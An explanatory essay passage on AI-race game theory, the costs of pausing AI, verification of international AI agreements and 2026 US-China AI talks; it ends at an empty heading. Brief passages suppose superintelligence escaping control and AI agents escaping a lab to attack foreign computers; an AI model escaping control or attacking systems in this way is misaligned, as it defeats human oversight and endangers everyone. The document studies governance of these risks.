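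Carlsmith also includes the risk that something else, such as an engineered pandemic, destroys civilisation while people wait. He puts this risk at 0.1% a year. He concludes that another year of waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. That seems achievable for a few years if the risk from AI starts at 20%, but much less so if it starts at 1%. Giving weight to future generations strengthens the case for delay, because they would lose far more from extinction than from a few years' wait.

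The economic cost varies even more. If advanced AI raised world growth from 3% to 5% a year, a year's delay would leave the world about 2% poorer in each later year than it would have been. If growth rose to 30%, the loss would be about 21%. Gan's model counts only the value of AI services that customers lose. The cheapest plan that meets the model's safety limit begins with seven and a half months of only safety research. Under this plan, customers lose about half the value of these services over two years, but only 4.1% over five.

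A pause would be worse for some people than for others. Bostrom notes that people who are old, sick or poor have more reason to want superintelligence soon, while the young and healthy would lose less by waiting for a safer version.

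## When is it in a state's own interest to stop?

Delaying AI by a year can benefit the world overall and still look like a net loss to the government that has to order it, because that government takes on the whole risk of falling behind while everyone shares the gain in safety. Many people conclude that no state will ever choose to stop. Whether they are right depends on how a government compares a disaster with losing the race, and on what it expects its rival to do.

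### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust problem

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at RAND, devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950. In the usual story, police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whether or not the other stays silent, so both talk and end up worse off than if both had kept silent. People who apply this to AI think each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race even though both would prefer that neither did.

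*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, disputes this with a very simple model. If nobody builds superintelligence, nothing changes. If one state builds it, that state wins unless it loses control of its AI, which is a disaster for everyone. If both try, each has an even chance of finishing first. Suppose that winning is worth 1, losing −1 and a disaster −9, with the present situation at 0. A state's average payoff then depends on the chance that a superintelligence escapes control:

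| What the two states do | Payoff at 5% risk | Payoff at 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 0 | 0 |
| It races, the rival stops | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| It stops, the rival races | −1.4 | −2.6 |
| Both race | −0.45 | −1.8 |

At 5% risk this is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is better if the rival stops (0.5 against 0) and also if the rival races (−0.45 against −1.4). At 20% risk, a state that knows its rival has stopped would rather stop too, because even an uncontested race is a bad gamble. But if the rival races, racing is still better than stopping. Game theorists often call this a stag hunt, and Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma. Both stopping and both racing are stable outcomes. In this example, a state should stop if it thinks its rival is more than 44% likely to stop.

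The game changes when the risk of disaster reaches 1/(1 + k), where k is how many times worse a disaster is than a win is good. With k = 9 that is 10%, and with k = 99 it is 1%. Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety campaigners whose argument the post reproduces, thought deterrence could not work unless the chance of doom was "well north of 50%". That would be right only if a disaster were no worse than a win is good. Ash argues more convincingly that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but building a superintelligence may amount to using it, so a state that discovers a rival's secret project too late cannot retaliate. The post's author concedes that checking and assurance are the hard part.

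In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so" (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). Someone in a prisoner's dilemma would have said no, because racing brings the largest gain when everyone else pauses. But Hassabis runs a company rather than a state, and he gave up nothing by answering as he did.

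### A leader and a follower

The two states in that example are identical, whereas America is ahead of China. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a race between a leader and a follower, each of which either races or stops. They use five quantities:

- Δ is the capability gap, which is 0 when the two are level.
- W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W.
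- C is the cost of losing control of a superintelligence, so a disaster is worth −C to both states.
- σ is uncertainty. The higher it is, the less the capability gap decides the outcome.
- s is the safety level, which is 1 for a state that stops and 0.85 for one that races. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of disaster.

If both states race or both stop, the leader wins with probability P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A state that races while its rival stops multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, where the boost B is (1 − s)/σ.

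Suppose σ = 0.1 and W = 1, so that the loser gets nothing. B is then 1.5, and racing multiplies a state's odds of winning by about 4.5. If the two states are level and the rival has stopped, racing raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%, a gain of 0.318. It also creates a 12.3% chance of disaster (15% of 82%), in which the state loses the win, worth 1, and also suffers C. Stopping is the better choice when 0.123 × (1 + C) exceeds 0.318, that is, when C is above 1.59.

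If the rival is racing, stopping achieves much less. It lowers the chance of disaster only from 15% to 12.3%, because the rival will probably win and could cause a disaster itself. It also lowers the state's chance of a safe win from 42.5% to 18%, so stopping alone is worthwhile only if C is above 8.86.

The general formulas give a cooperation threshold, above which the leader stops if the follower stops:

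C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1

They also give a unilateral threshold, above which the leader stops even if the follower races:

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1

The follower's thresholds are the same with P in place of 1 − P. For two level states, the payoffs change with C as follows:

| What the two states do | C = 1 | C = 4 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
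| It races, the rival stops | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.53 |
| It stops, the rival races | 0.06 | −0.31 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |

At C = 1 the states are in a prisoner's dilemma, at C = 4 they have a trust problem, and at C = 10 each stops whatever the other does. When C is 2, a state should stop if it thinks its rival is at least 79% likely to stop too. That threshold falls to 31% when C is 4 and 13% when C is 6. So if governments fear a disaster enough, stopping can be rational even when agreements and inspections are quite imperfect.

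The realistic size of C depends on how bad a disaster would be compared with losing to the rival. When W is 1, a safe loss is worth 0, so a C of 4 means that a disaster is four times as far below losing as winning is above it. Someone who expects loss of control to cause human extinction, and a Chinese victory to leave most Americans alive, might choose a much higher number. A leader who considers Chinese rule as bad as extinction would set C at 0 and race. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's older model, a disaster is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy, so the model leaves out the cases in which fear of disaster outweighs fear of the enemy.

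### When the follower keeps racing

The choice changes when one state has a lead. At Δ = 0.2, the leader wins 88% of the time if both states make the same choice. If C is 2, the leader stops even if the follower races, because stopping cuts the chance of disaster from 15% to under 6% and still leaves the leader a 62% chance of winning. The follower races because that raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

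Roussel and colleagues call this case Subversion and name three others. With σ = 0.1 and W = 1, the ranges of C are:

| Case | Result | Level states (Δ = 0) | Clear leader (Δ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.59 | Below 1.35 |
| Trust | Both stop or both race | 1.59 to 8.86 | Never |
| Subversion | Leader stops, follower races | Never | 1.35 to 3.56 |
| Safe Harmony | Both stop | Above 8.86 | Above 3.56 |

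Once Δ passes about 0.13, where the leader would win 79% of equal contests, the leader no longer needs to trust anyone, and the outcome depends on whether the follower is frightened enough to join. So if America is far enough ahead, China's willingness to stop depends more on how dangerous Chinese leaders think superintelligence is than on whether they trust America to stop. The usual American argument is that China will stop only if it has that trust.

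An experiment lends some support to the worry about followers. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a race in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Players tended to choose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and also when their opponent had just chosen it.

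Neither preregistered hypothesis held up. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference, and people's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The finding about falling behind came from later exploration of the data, and its statistical significance depended on how the researchers built the analysis. The risk was also private, whereas a superintelligence that escapes control threatens both sides. Still, if governments respond as weakly to the size of the danger as these players did, convincing them that C is high will do less than the model implies.

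The thresholds also depend on W, which measures how bad losing is, and on σ. If losing is less bad (W = 0.7), level states have a cooperation threshold of 0.81 and a unilateral threshold of 5.91. W is close to 1 if, as Trump claims, whoever wins AI wins, but it is lower if followers can copy a leader within months, which makes stopping easier to justify. With W back at 1, raising σ to 0.2 lowers the thresholds to 0.76 and 2.16, because racing then does less to change who wins.

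### Weak points in the model

None of these quantities has a natural unit. Nobody can convert a lead of seven or eight months into a value of Δ, and governments don't publish their estimates of C. It's more useful to estimate America's chance of winning if both countries raced, and to choose Δ/σ to match. Even then, the numbers only show how the quantities affect one another, and they aren't enough to determine what a president should do.

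Roussel and colleagues assume a 15% risk based on surveys of researchers, which are a poor guide to the true figure. The assumed risk also determines how much faster a racing state moves, since B depends on 1 − s, so a lower risk means a smaller speed boost. If the risk is 5% instead, the cooperation threshold for level states rises from 1.59 to 2.93, but the unilateral threshold falls from 8.86 to 5.16.

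They also describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one of the two states always builds it. σ in effect measures luck, which makes it roughly the inverse of "decisiveness" in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. A government that doubts superintelligence is possible would need a different model.

The model also assumes that a moratorium ends with somebody winning safely. When both states stop, each keeps its usual chance of getting the full prize, now with no risk. That may describe a pause during which researchers solve the safety problem, but not a ban that keeps superintelligence from being built. Suppose instead that a ban preserves the present situation, which a state values at v. If the state broke the ban, it would have no competition and would be certain to win, with the same 15% chance of disaster. It should therefore keep to the ban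 if v is greater than 0.85 − 0.15C. This requires C to be above 2.33 if the present situation is worth half as much as winning, and above 4 if it is worth a quarter as much. A country content with its position therefore has more reason to accept a ban than one that hopes to overturn the existing order.

Another assumption may make stopping alone look worse than it is: the race ends when one state builds superintelligence, so only the winner's precautions matter. But the loser might finish its own system later. Suppose both states always build one eventually, and each racing state's system has a separate 15% chance of causing a disaster that the other state's system can't prevent. The chance of disaster is then 28% if both states race and 15% if only one does. For level states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the cooperation threshold falls to about 1.3 and the unilateral threshold to about 1.6. With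 the thresholds this close, a government that would stop alongside its rival would often stop alone as well. The case for stopping alone therefore depends heavily on whether the first superintelligence could prevent or control the others.

The model also has only two players. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study a race among several firms and find that, above a critical number of competitors, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Countries differ from firms, and only two countries are now near the frontier, but an agreement between America and China might become harder to keep if others caught up.

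### Whose interest, and whose beliefs?

The people who decide for a state can have interests that differ from the country's. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge this and mention the American president's four-year term, which can favour choices that help the ruling party now over those that help the country later. A reader's comment on the forum post points to a more personal conflict: superintelligence could let someone in power live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. An ageing leader might accept a risk that younger citizens would refuse.

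The two governments may also disagree about the danger. Suppose they are level, America puts C at 4, and China puts it at 1. China will race whatever America does. America would stop alongside China but won't stop alone, so both race. In this example, convincing only one government of the danger achieves nothing. Each may also suspect the other of exaggerating its fears to slow its rival down.

Roussel and colleagues think that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. Their evidence includes the 2023 open letter, polls in which 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the government safety institutes that followed. Most of this shows concern among researchers and the Western public, and is weak evidence about the people who would have to order a halt. They also cite Joe Biden's executive order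 on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Xi Jinping's remarks on the risk of losing control of AI, mentioned in the forum post, are more relevant to the model, though the post's author is unsure what to make of them.

Two of the seven authors list an affiliation with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. That affiliation matters less for the algebra, which anyone can check, than for the choice of inputs and the optimistic reading of public opinion. The authors concede that there currently appears to be limited room for a moratorium.

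### RAND's version

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches a similar dividing line from different assumptions. Two equal countries each choose between baseline development and accelerated development, which neglects precautions. The country that gets AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the other gets AGI first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, the added danger reduces both countries' payoffs by c.

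| What the two countries do | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Both choose baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B |
| It accelerates, the rival doesn't | (1 − x)A + xB − c |
| It doesn't accelerate, the rival does | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| Both accelerate | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and a trust problem if it is smaller. Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 20%. Accelerating against a careful rival then raises a country's chance of getting A instead of B by 30 percentage points, which is worth 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. If c is above 2.4, both countries can safely choose baseline development.

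The test has the same form as Roussel and colleagues' cooperation threshold, which also weighs a better chance of winning against a greater expected cost. The models differ in how they treat a country that holds back alone. In RAND's model, c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so holding back alone never lowers the risk. A country's best reply to an accelerating rival is therefore to accelerate, however terrible the disaster, so neither Subversion nor Safe Harmony can occur. The RAND researchers acknowledge that the result would change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one, which seems likely.

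In the model, "baseline" means ordinary development with precautions, which still produces AGI. The result therefore supports an agreement to be careful more directly than it supports a moratorium.

Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose again and again until AGI arrives. In the meantime each earns something from ordinary AI. If 1 − p is the chance that AGI arrives in any one round, baseline development by both is stable when

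[(1 − p)/p] × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < the extra interim return from staying careful

If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, the first factor is about 0.05, so a small commercial benefit from careful development can outweigh a large temptation to cheat. At 50%, the factor is 1, and the benefit must be about nineteen times as large to outweigh the same temptation. Short timelines therefore make this kind of cooperation harder, just when the danger seems most urgent. Countries can also deter cheating by threatening to accelerate permanently if the other cheats, but this threat is weaker when few rounds may be left.

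Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which America and China end up sabotaging each other. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play or preemptive strikes makes matters worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds an existential risk that accumulates over time.

Fear of a disaster isn't always enough to make a state stop, though. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan models the race as a contest to act first and argues that states may rationally race even when they expect racing to leave them worse off. The disaster would hit every state, so a state that stops doesn't escape it. The same trap appears in the middle range of Roussel and colleagues' model, where each state races because it expects the other to race. Tan and Roussel's group disagree mostly about whether anything can change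 that expectation.

### Stopping, watching and starting again

Real governments can stop, see what the rival does and then resume. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change their speed of development at any moment, and suggest that the results might also apply to America and China. In their model, safety knowledge advances at a steady speed g, and the top speed of development is 1. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

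A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Let g be the speed of safety research, and let h be the effective hazard, the constant risk that would give racing the same value it actually has. Slowing to the speed of safety research can be stable if h is at least (1 − g)(α − β), and permanent racing stops being stable if h is above (1 − g)α. Between these thresholds, either restraint or racing can be stable. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, restraint becomes possible at h = 0.5 and racing breaks down above h = 1. If safety research moves faster, at g = 0.9, the thresholds fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research therefore makes restraint easier to sustain as well as more useful, because a firm that keeps pace with it gives up less growth.

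The firms care only about their own profits, so a government that also cared about its citizens' lives would have more reason to hold back. But if capability is already far ahead of safety, the danger continues during a pause, and the leader would lose so much by waiting for safety to catch up that it prefers to keep racing.

Secrecy also makes restraint harder. If rivals can see only released models, a firm can build a lead in private before they respond. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint then holds only if firms release models soon enough after building them. This is a problem when the leading American labs hold back models stronger than the ones the public can use.

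In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm that stops can't start again, and they ask how much trust it needs in its rival before it will stop. Each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. If trust is low, both race until disaster strikes. At a middle level of trust, they may stop immediately or race until disaster. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Detection also matters, because a firm that stops wants its rival to notice quickly.

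But quicker detection can also backfire. Each firm prefers to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped, and with better monitoring it loses less by waiting for that confirmation. At the middle level of trust, a modest improvement can therefore keep both firms from stopping early when they otherwise would have. Stopping at once becomes the best choice for both again only if detection gets faster still.

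## Could an agreement be verified and enforced?

A government that would stop if its rival stopped needs a way to know whether the rival has. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, concluded that states could not yet verify rules about what happens inside data centres, but probably could after a few years of serious work. They deliberately assumed difficult conditions, in which developers can train models across many small sites almost as efficiently as in one large one, algorithms improve quickly, and armies and spy agencies use AI for secret work. But a few years may be too long if the AI Futures Project is right to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

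### What would inspectors look for?

An agreement could limit large training runs, stocks of chips, the use of AI to build AI, or research on better algorithms. These leave very different traces:

| Activity | What outsiders can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Big data centres and their power supply | What the chips are computing |
| Stocks of AI chips | Output and sales of the few companies that make them | Smuggled chips and old, unrecorded stock |
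| Using AI to build AI | Almost nothing | Nearly everything, because it looks like serving customers |
| Research on algorithms | Published papers and who works where | Ideas and small experiments |

Chips are the easiest of these to control, because they are physical objects that few factories can make. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of one set of proposals says that governments would also need to know how others use their chips and what the resulting AIs can do. (MIRI is a research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded.) *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that testing the models companies sell would miss AI that a company or government uses only in private, for example for cyberattacks or unsafe research.

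### Registering and locating chips

A chip registry would record each advanced chip's serial number, owner and location, starting at the factory, and owners would have to report every sale or move. Inspectors could then check a sample. If a company declares 100,000 chips but has secretly moved 2% of them, an inspector who asks to see 150 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.98^150).

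A registry can't reveal chips that were never registered, such as smuggled chips or those that companies bought before it began. If the world's stock doubled every year, a registry of all new chips would cover half the total after one year and seven-eighths after three. But if a pause also stopped chip production, the unregistered share would shrink only as old chips wore out. Registration exposes some commercial information but doesn't give outsiders access to laboratories. Manufacturers and export officials already keep sales and licence records, but no international registry exists.

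A location check can detect a chip that has left its declared site. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Someone cheating could delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but would have to tamper with the chip or copy its secret key to make it seem closer. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software of this kind.

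Tracking a chip's location does not reveal what it is computing, so it is one of the less intrusive verification methods, but governments may still distrust it. In July 2025, after American legislators proposed tracking exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to ask whether its H20 chips contained backdoors. Nvidia said they did not. Beijing would probably be just as suspicious of any tracking system that the United States designed alone.

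### Watching from outside

Governments can use satellites to find large data centres during construction, without anyone's permission, by looking for their size, cooling equipment and power lines. A site with 100,000 advanced chips might draw about 200 megawatts, about as much as 160,000 American homes. Epoch AI already uses commercial satellite images to track the construction of some of these sites.

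A country could avoid attention by dividing the same chips among 100 sites, each drawing about two megawatts, no more than many factories do. Neither electricity use nor satellite photographs reveal what the chips are computing. Harack and colleagues therefore give satellites and spies the supporting role of catching governments that leave sites out of their declarations.

Outside monitoring would work better for a complete shutdown, because it is much easier to confirm that a data centre has stopped drawing power than to learn what it is computing. But most proposals for a pause would leave existing AI services running, so inspectors would have to tell permitted work from banned work.

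### Looking inside data centres

Inspectors in a data centre can count the chips and check how they are connected. Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange huge amounts of data, whereas a small group of chips can run a trained model to answer customers' questions. An agreement could therefore restrict training while still letting companies serve customers, by allowing only slow connections between small groups of chips. This would be less effective if developers learned to train efficiently over slow connections.

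To check the computations themselves, inspectors would need access to code and data that companies and armies want to keep secret. Harack and colleagues describe a way around this:

1. Equipment in the data centre produces a "cryptographic commitment" for each computation, a short string that fixes the data without revealing it.
2. The developer later sends the full record, in encrypted form, to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and inspected.
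3. Computers there check that the record matches the string, so the developer can't substitute a harmless one.
4. They test whether the computation broke the rules, and release only the result.

Some leading chips already have security features that could produce these strings. Adding new features to chips would take years, and nobody can verify the entire structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Older factories could make separate equipment that monitors network traffic, so it might be ready after several months of focused work, but its cost and difficulty at scale are unknown. For armies that won't reveal where their AI runs, Harack and colleagues suggest researching monitored containers of chips that could be moved to secret locations.

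This would be far less intrusive than handing over the code, but foreigners would still have to inspect the hardware and monitor it for tampering. The complete system does not exist, although its parts do. It would also reveal nothing about an undeclared data centre, so it would have to be used alongside a chip registry and satellites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers more than 20 mechanisms and arranges them in six layers, partly because the weakest part of a scheme limits how well the whole scheme works.

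### Evaluators and whistleblowers

Resident evaluators are outsiders who work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. They can see unreleased models, read internal plans and ask researchers how much of their work AI does. This makes them one of the few ways to detect whether a company is using AI to build AI. METR could estimate how much AI had sped up work at Anthropic because its team saw internal data, which satellites can't collect.

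Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, according to Amodei, but no rival government has such access. Granting it would be extremely intrusive, since a Chinese evaluator at OpenAI could learn methods that Chinese spies want. Beijing might not believe an American evaluator who said that OpenAI was complying. A company could also move a banned project to a building the evaluators never visit. Harack and colleagues think verification schemes that rely on people are quick to set up but too unreliable to support an agreement on their own.

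Whistleblowers can expose what evaluators never see, including secret research on algorithms. If a hidden project employs 500 people and each has a 0.1% chance of reporting it in a given quarter, the chance that at least one does so that quarter is about 39%. A government could lower that chance by using fewer people, choosing loyal ones, telling each only part of the plan or threatening their families. Since January 2026, California has protected some AI employees who report catastrophic risks. A Chinese engineer would have far less protection, so an agreement might have to offer asylum, which many governments would regard as a reward for treason.

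### When does cheating pay?

Suppose inspectors visit every quarter, and each visit has a 20% chance of finding a hidden project. The chance that the project escapes six visits is 0.8^6, or 26%, so the inspectors have about a 74% chance of finding it within eighteen months. If whistleblowers have a separate 10% chance of exposing it each quarter, the chance of discovery in that time rises to 86%.

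That calculation assumes each visit's chance of success is independent of the others. Suppose instead there is a 50% chance the project is somewhere the inspectors will never look, and otherwise each visit has a 40% chance of finding it. The first visit still has a 20% chance of success, but the chance that at least one of six visits succeeds is only 48%. A different method that covers the places inspectors miss helps more than additional inspections of the same kind.

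Whether cheating pays also depends on what the cheat could gain or lose. Let d be the chance of detection before the project succeeds, G the gain from success and L the loss from punishment. If keeping the agreement is worth 0, cheating pays on average when (1 − d)G is greater than dL. To deter it, L must be at least G(1 − d)/d:

| Inspections before the project succeeds | Chance of detection | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain |
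|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.0 |
| 2 | 36% | 1.8 |
| 6 | 74% | 0.36 |
| 12 | 93% | 0.07 |

A quick project is therefore much harder to deter than a slow one. In the model from *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower could catch up in under six months after both sides had complied for two years. It would face at most two inspections, so the penalty would have to be nearly twice the gain to deter cheating.

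The other countries also have to be willing to impose the penalty. If there is only a 50% chance that they will, the penalty must be twice as large to deter cheating equally well. They could cut off the cheating country's supply of chips or impose trade sanctions, but sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them. They could resume their own development, which is easy to threaten but brings back the danger that the agreement was meant to reduce. They could also bomb the cheating country's data centres, but that might start a war.

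If a secret AI project would bring a decisive strategic advantage, any punishment has to come before it succeeds. The gain would also be so large that even a 74% chance of detection might not deter a government from trying. But the government would expect to gain less if it feared losing control of the AI, and less still if a rival could copy the result within months.

Punishing a country too quickly is also dangerous. If inspectors check 500 sites every quarter and wrongly suspect 1% of them, they will raise five false alarms each time. An agreement would need a way to investigate suspicions before anyone retaliated.

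Researchers have paid much less attention to enforcement than to detection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the paper that MIRI summarises, assumes strong political will and leaves enforcement out. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists proportionate responses to violations as a topic for further research.

### Why better algorithms weaken compute limits

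Suppose governments ban training runs that use at least as much compute as 10,000 of today's chips running for three months. If better algorithms halve the compute needed every eight months, as in the estimate Carlsmith cites, a developer could get the same result in the same time with 1,250 chips after two years and about 160 after four. Inspectors would then have to look for two or three cabinets instead of enormous buildings.

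Governments could halve the limit every eight months to keep up. But they would have to inspect more and more places, including universities and ordinary companies, and might eventually have to regulate gaming hardware. Harack and colleagues note that the most powerful consumer graphics processors are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. Setting the right limit would also require knowing how fast algorithms were improving, which would be difficult if the best labs kept their methods secret.

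Compute is only a rough proxy for danger. A developer can improve a finished model with further training or by letting it work on each problem for longer, and a limit on the original training run may not cover either. Restricting research on algorithms would keep a compute limit effective for longer, but that research is the hardest activity to observe. A compute limit is therefore most useful as a temporary measure, while dangerous training still needs large sites.

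### Nuclear inspections and a biological promise

Not every major arms control treaty provides for inspections, but under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the agency's methods one at a time to see what they could contribute to AI agreements. IAEA inspectors count nuclear material, take samples and seal equipment, and AI inspectors might similarly count and seal chips.

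Nuclear inspections have worked imperfectly. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites but missed a secret weapons programme, partly because they had little power to look elsewhere. Governments later agreed to give inspectors wider access, but only in countries that accepted it. In North Korea, inspectors found discrepancies in the country's declarations in 1992, but enforcement failed. Despite years of pressure, North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

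The United States and the Soviet Union went further in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which they destroyed 2,692 missiles. American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Harack and colleagues credit new ways of verifying missiles with making such agreements possible. But in 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the treaty with a new missile, and it withdrew in 2019 after failing to change Russia's behaviour.

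The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 with no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned much more in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain.

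Talks on adding inspections to the convention collapsed in 2001. American officials argued that inspections would expose companies' secrets without reliably catching cheats, and AI companies could make the same complaint today. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks new tools could make AI agreements credible without exposing such secrets, though the 2001 negotiators had nothing comparable.

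Advanced AI chips, like enriched uranium, are hard to make and can be counted. Algorithms are more like biological research, which takes place in small laboratories and also has peaceful uses. An agreement based on chips could therefore copy much of the nuclear system, while a ban on certain research would have many of the weaknesses of the Biological Weapons Convention. Some military uses of AI would be even harder to control. Harack and colleagues think robust agreements on cyberweapon development are infeasible, because states can develop and store these weapons in secret.

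### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

The two governments have agreed to talk about AI, warn each other about incidents and keep people involved in major military decisions, but they have not agreed to limit AI development.

The United States and China held their first official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, six months before Biden and Xi's agreement on nuclear launch decisions. The Geneva channel lapsed when the American presidency changed hands, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the dialogue Trump and Xi had agreed on in May 2026 began in September as part of trade talks.

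Xi then paid a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the two countries established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and agreed to set up a communication channel for SI incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The Chinese State Council's version, shown beside the American one in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost identical but uses "AI" throughout.

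Some people have compared the incident channel with the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026), public statements had still not specified by mid-November who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

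The governments also described the purpose of the talks differently. According to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the two leaders had agreed to use the dialogue well and jointly prevent the misuse of AI. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). A treaty with international inspectors would be hard to reconcile with Kratsios's position.

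Before the next summit, Bessent expected the dialogue to include sharing methods of testing AI (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump rejected global AI regulation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how this will work.

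A warning channel could still be valuable. If AI agents escaped from an American lab and attacked Chinese computers, a quick call might persuade Beijing that Washington hadn't ordered the attack. But each government would report only what it knew and chose to share. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI missed warnings for weeks, so the American government would have had nothing to pass on. A call can also go unanswered, as when China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

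In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend regular, narrowly focused meetings, modelled partly on the two countries' military talks about safety at sea. Those talks began in 1998, but Beijing suspended them in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan.

To turn the present agreements into a verified limit, the two governments would have to define what they were limiting, declare their chips and data centres, admit inspectors and settle how to respond to violations. The United States and the Soviet Union opened the Cold War hotline in 1963 and first limited strategic nuclear weapons in 1972, but did not sign a treaty letting inspectors into each other's missile sites until 1987.

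## What lies between full speed and a complete stop?

America and China have agreed to discuss AI, but they have not agreed to limit it. A company or government that wants more time for safety work can still slow down without such an agreement. In the autumn of 2026, the heads of leading American labs proposed several ways to do so. The most detailed plan came from Dario Amodei, who at the start of the year had thought slowing down was impossible.

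### Amodei's plan

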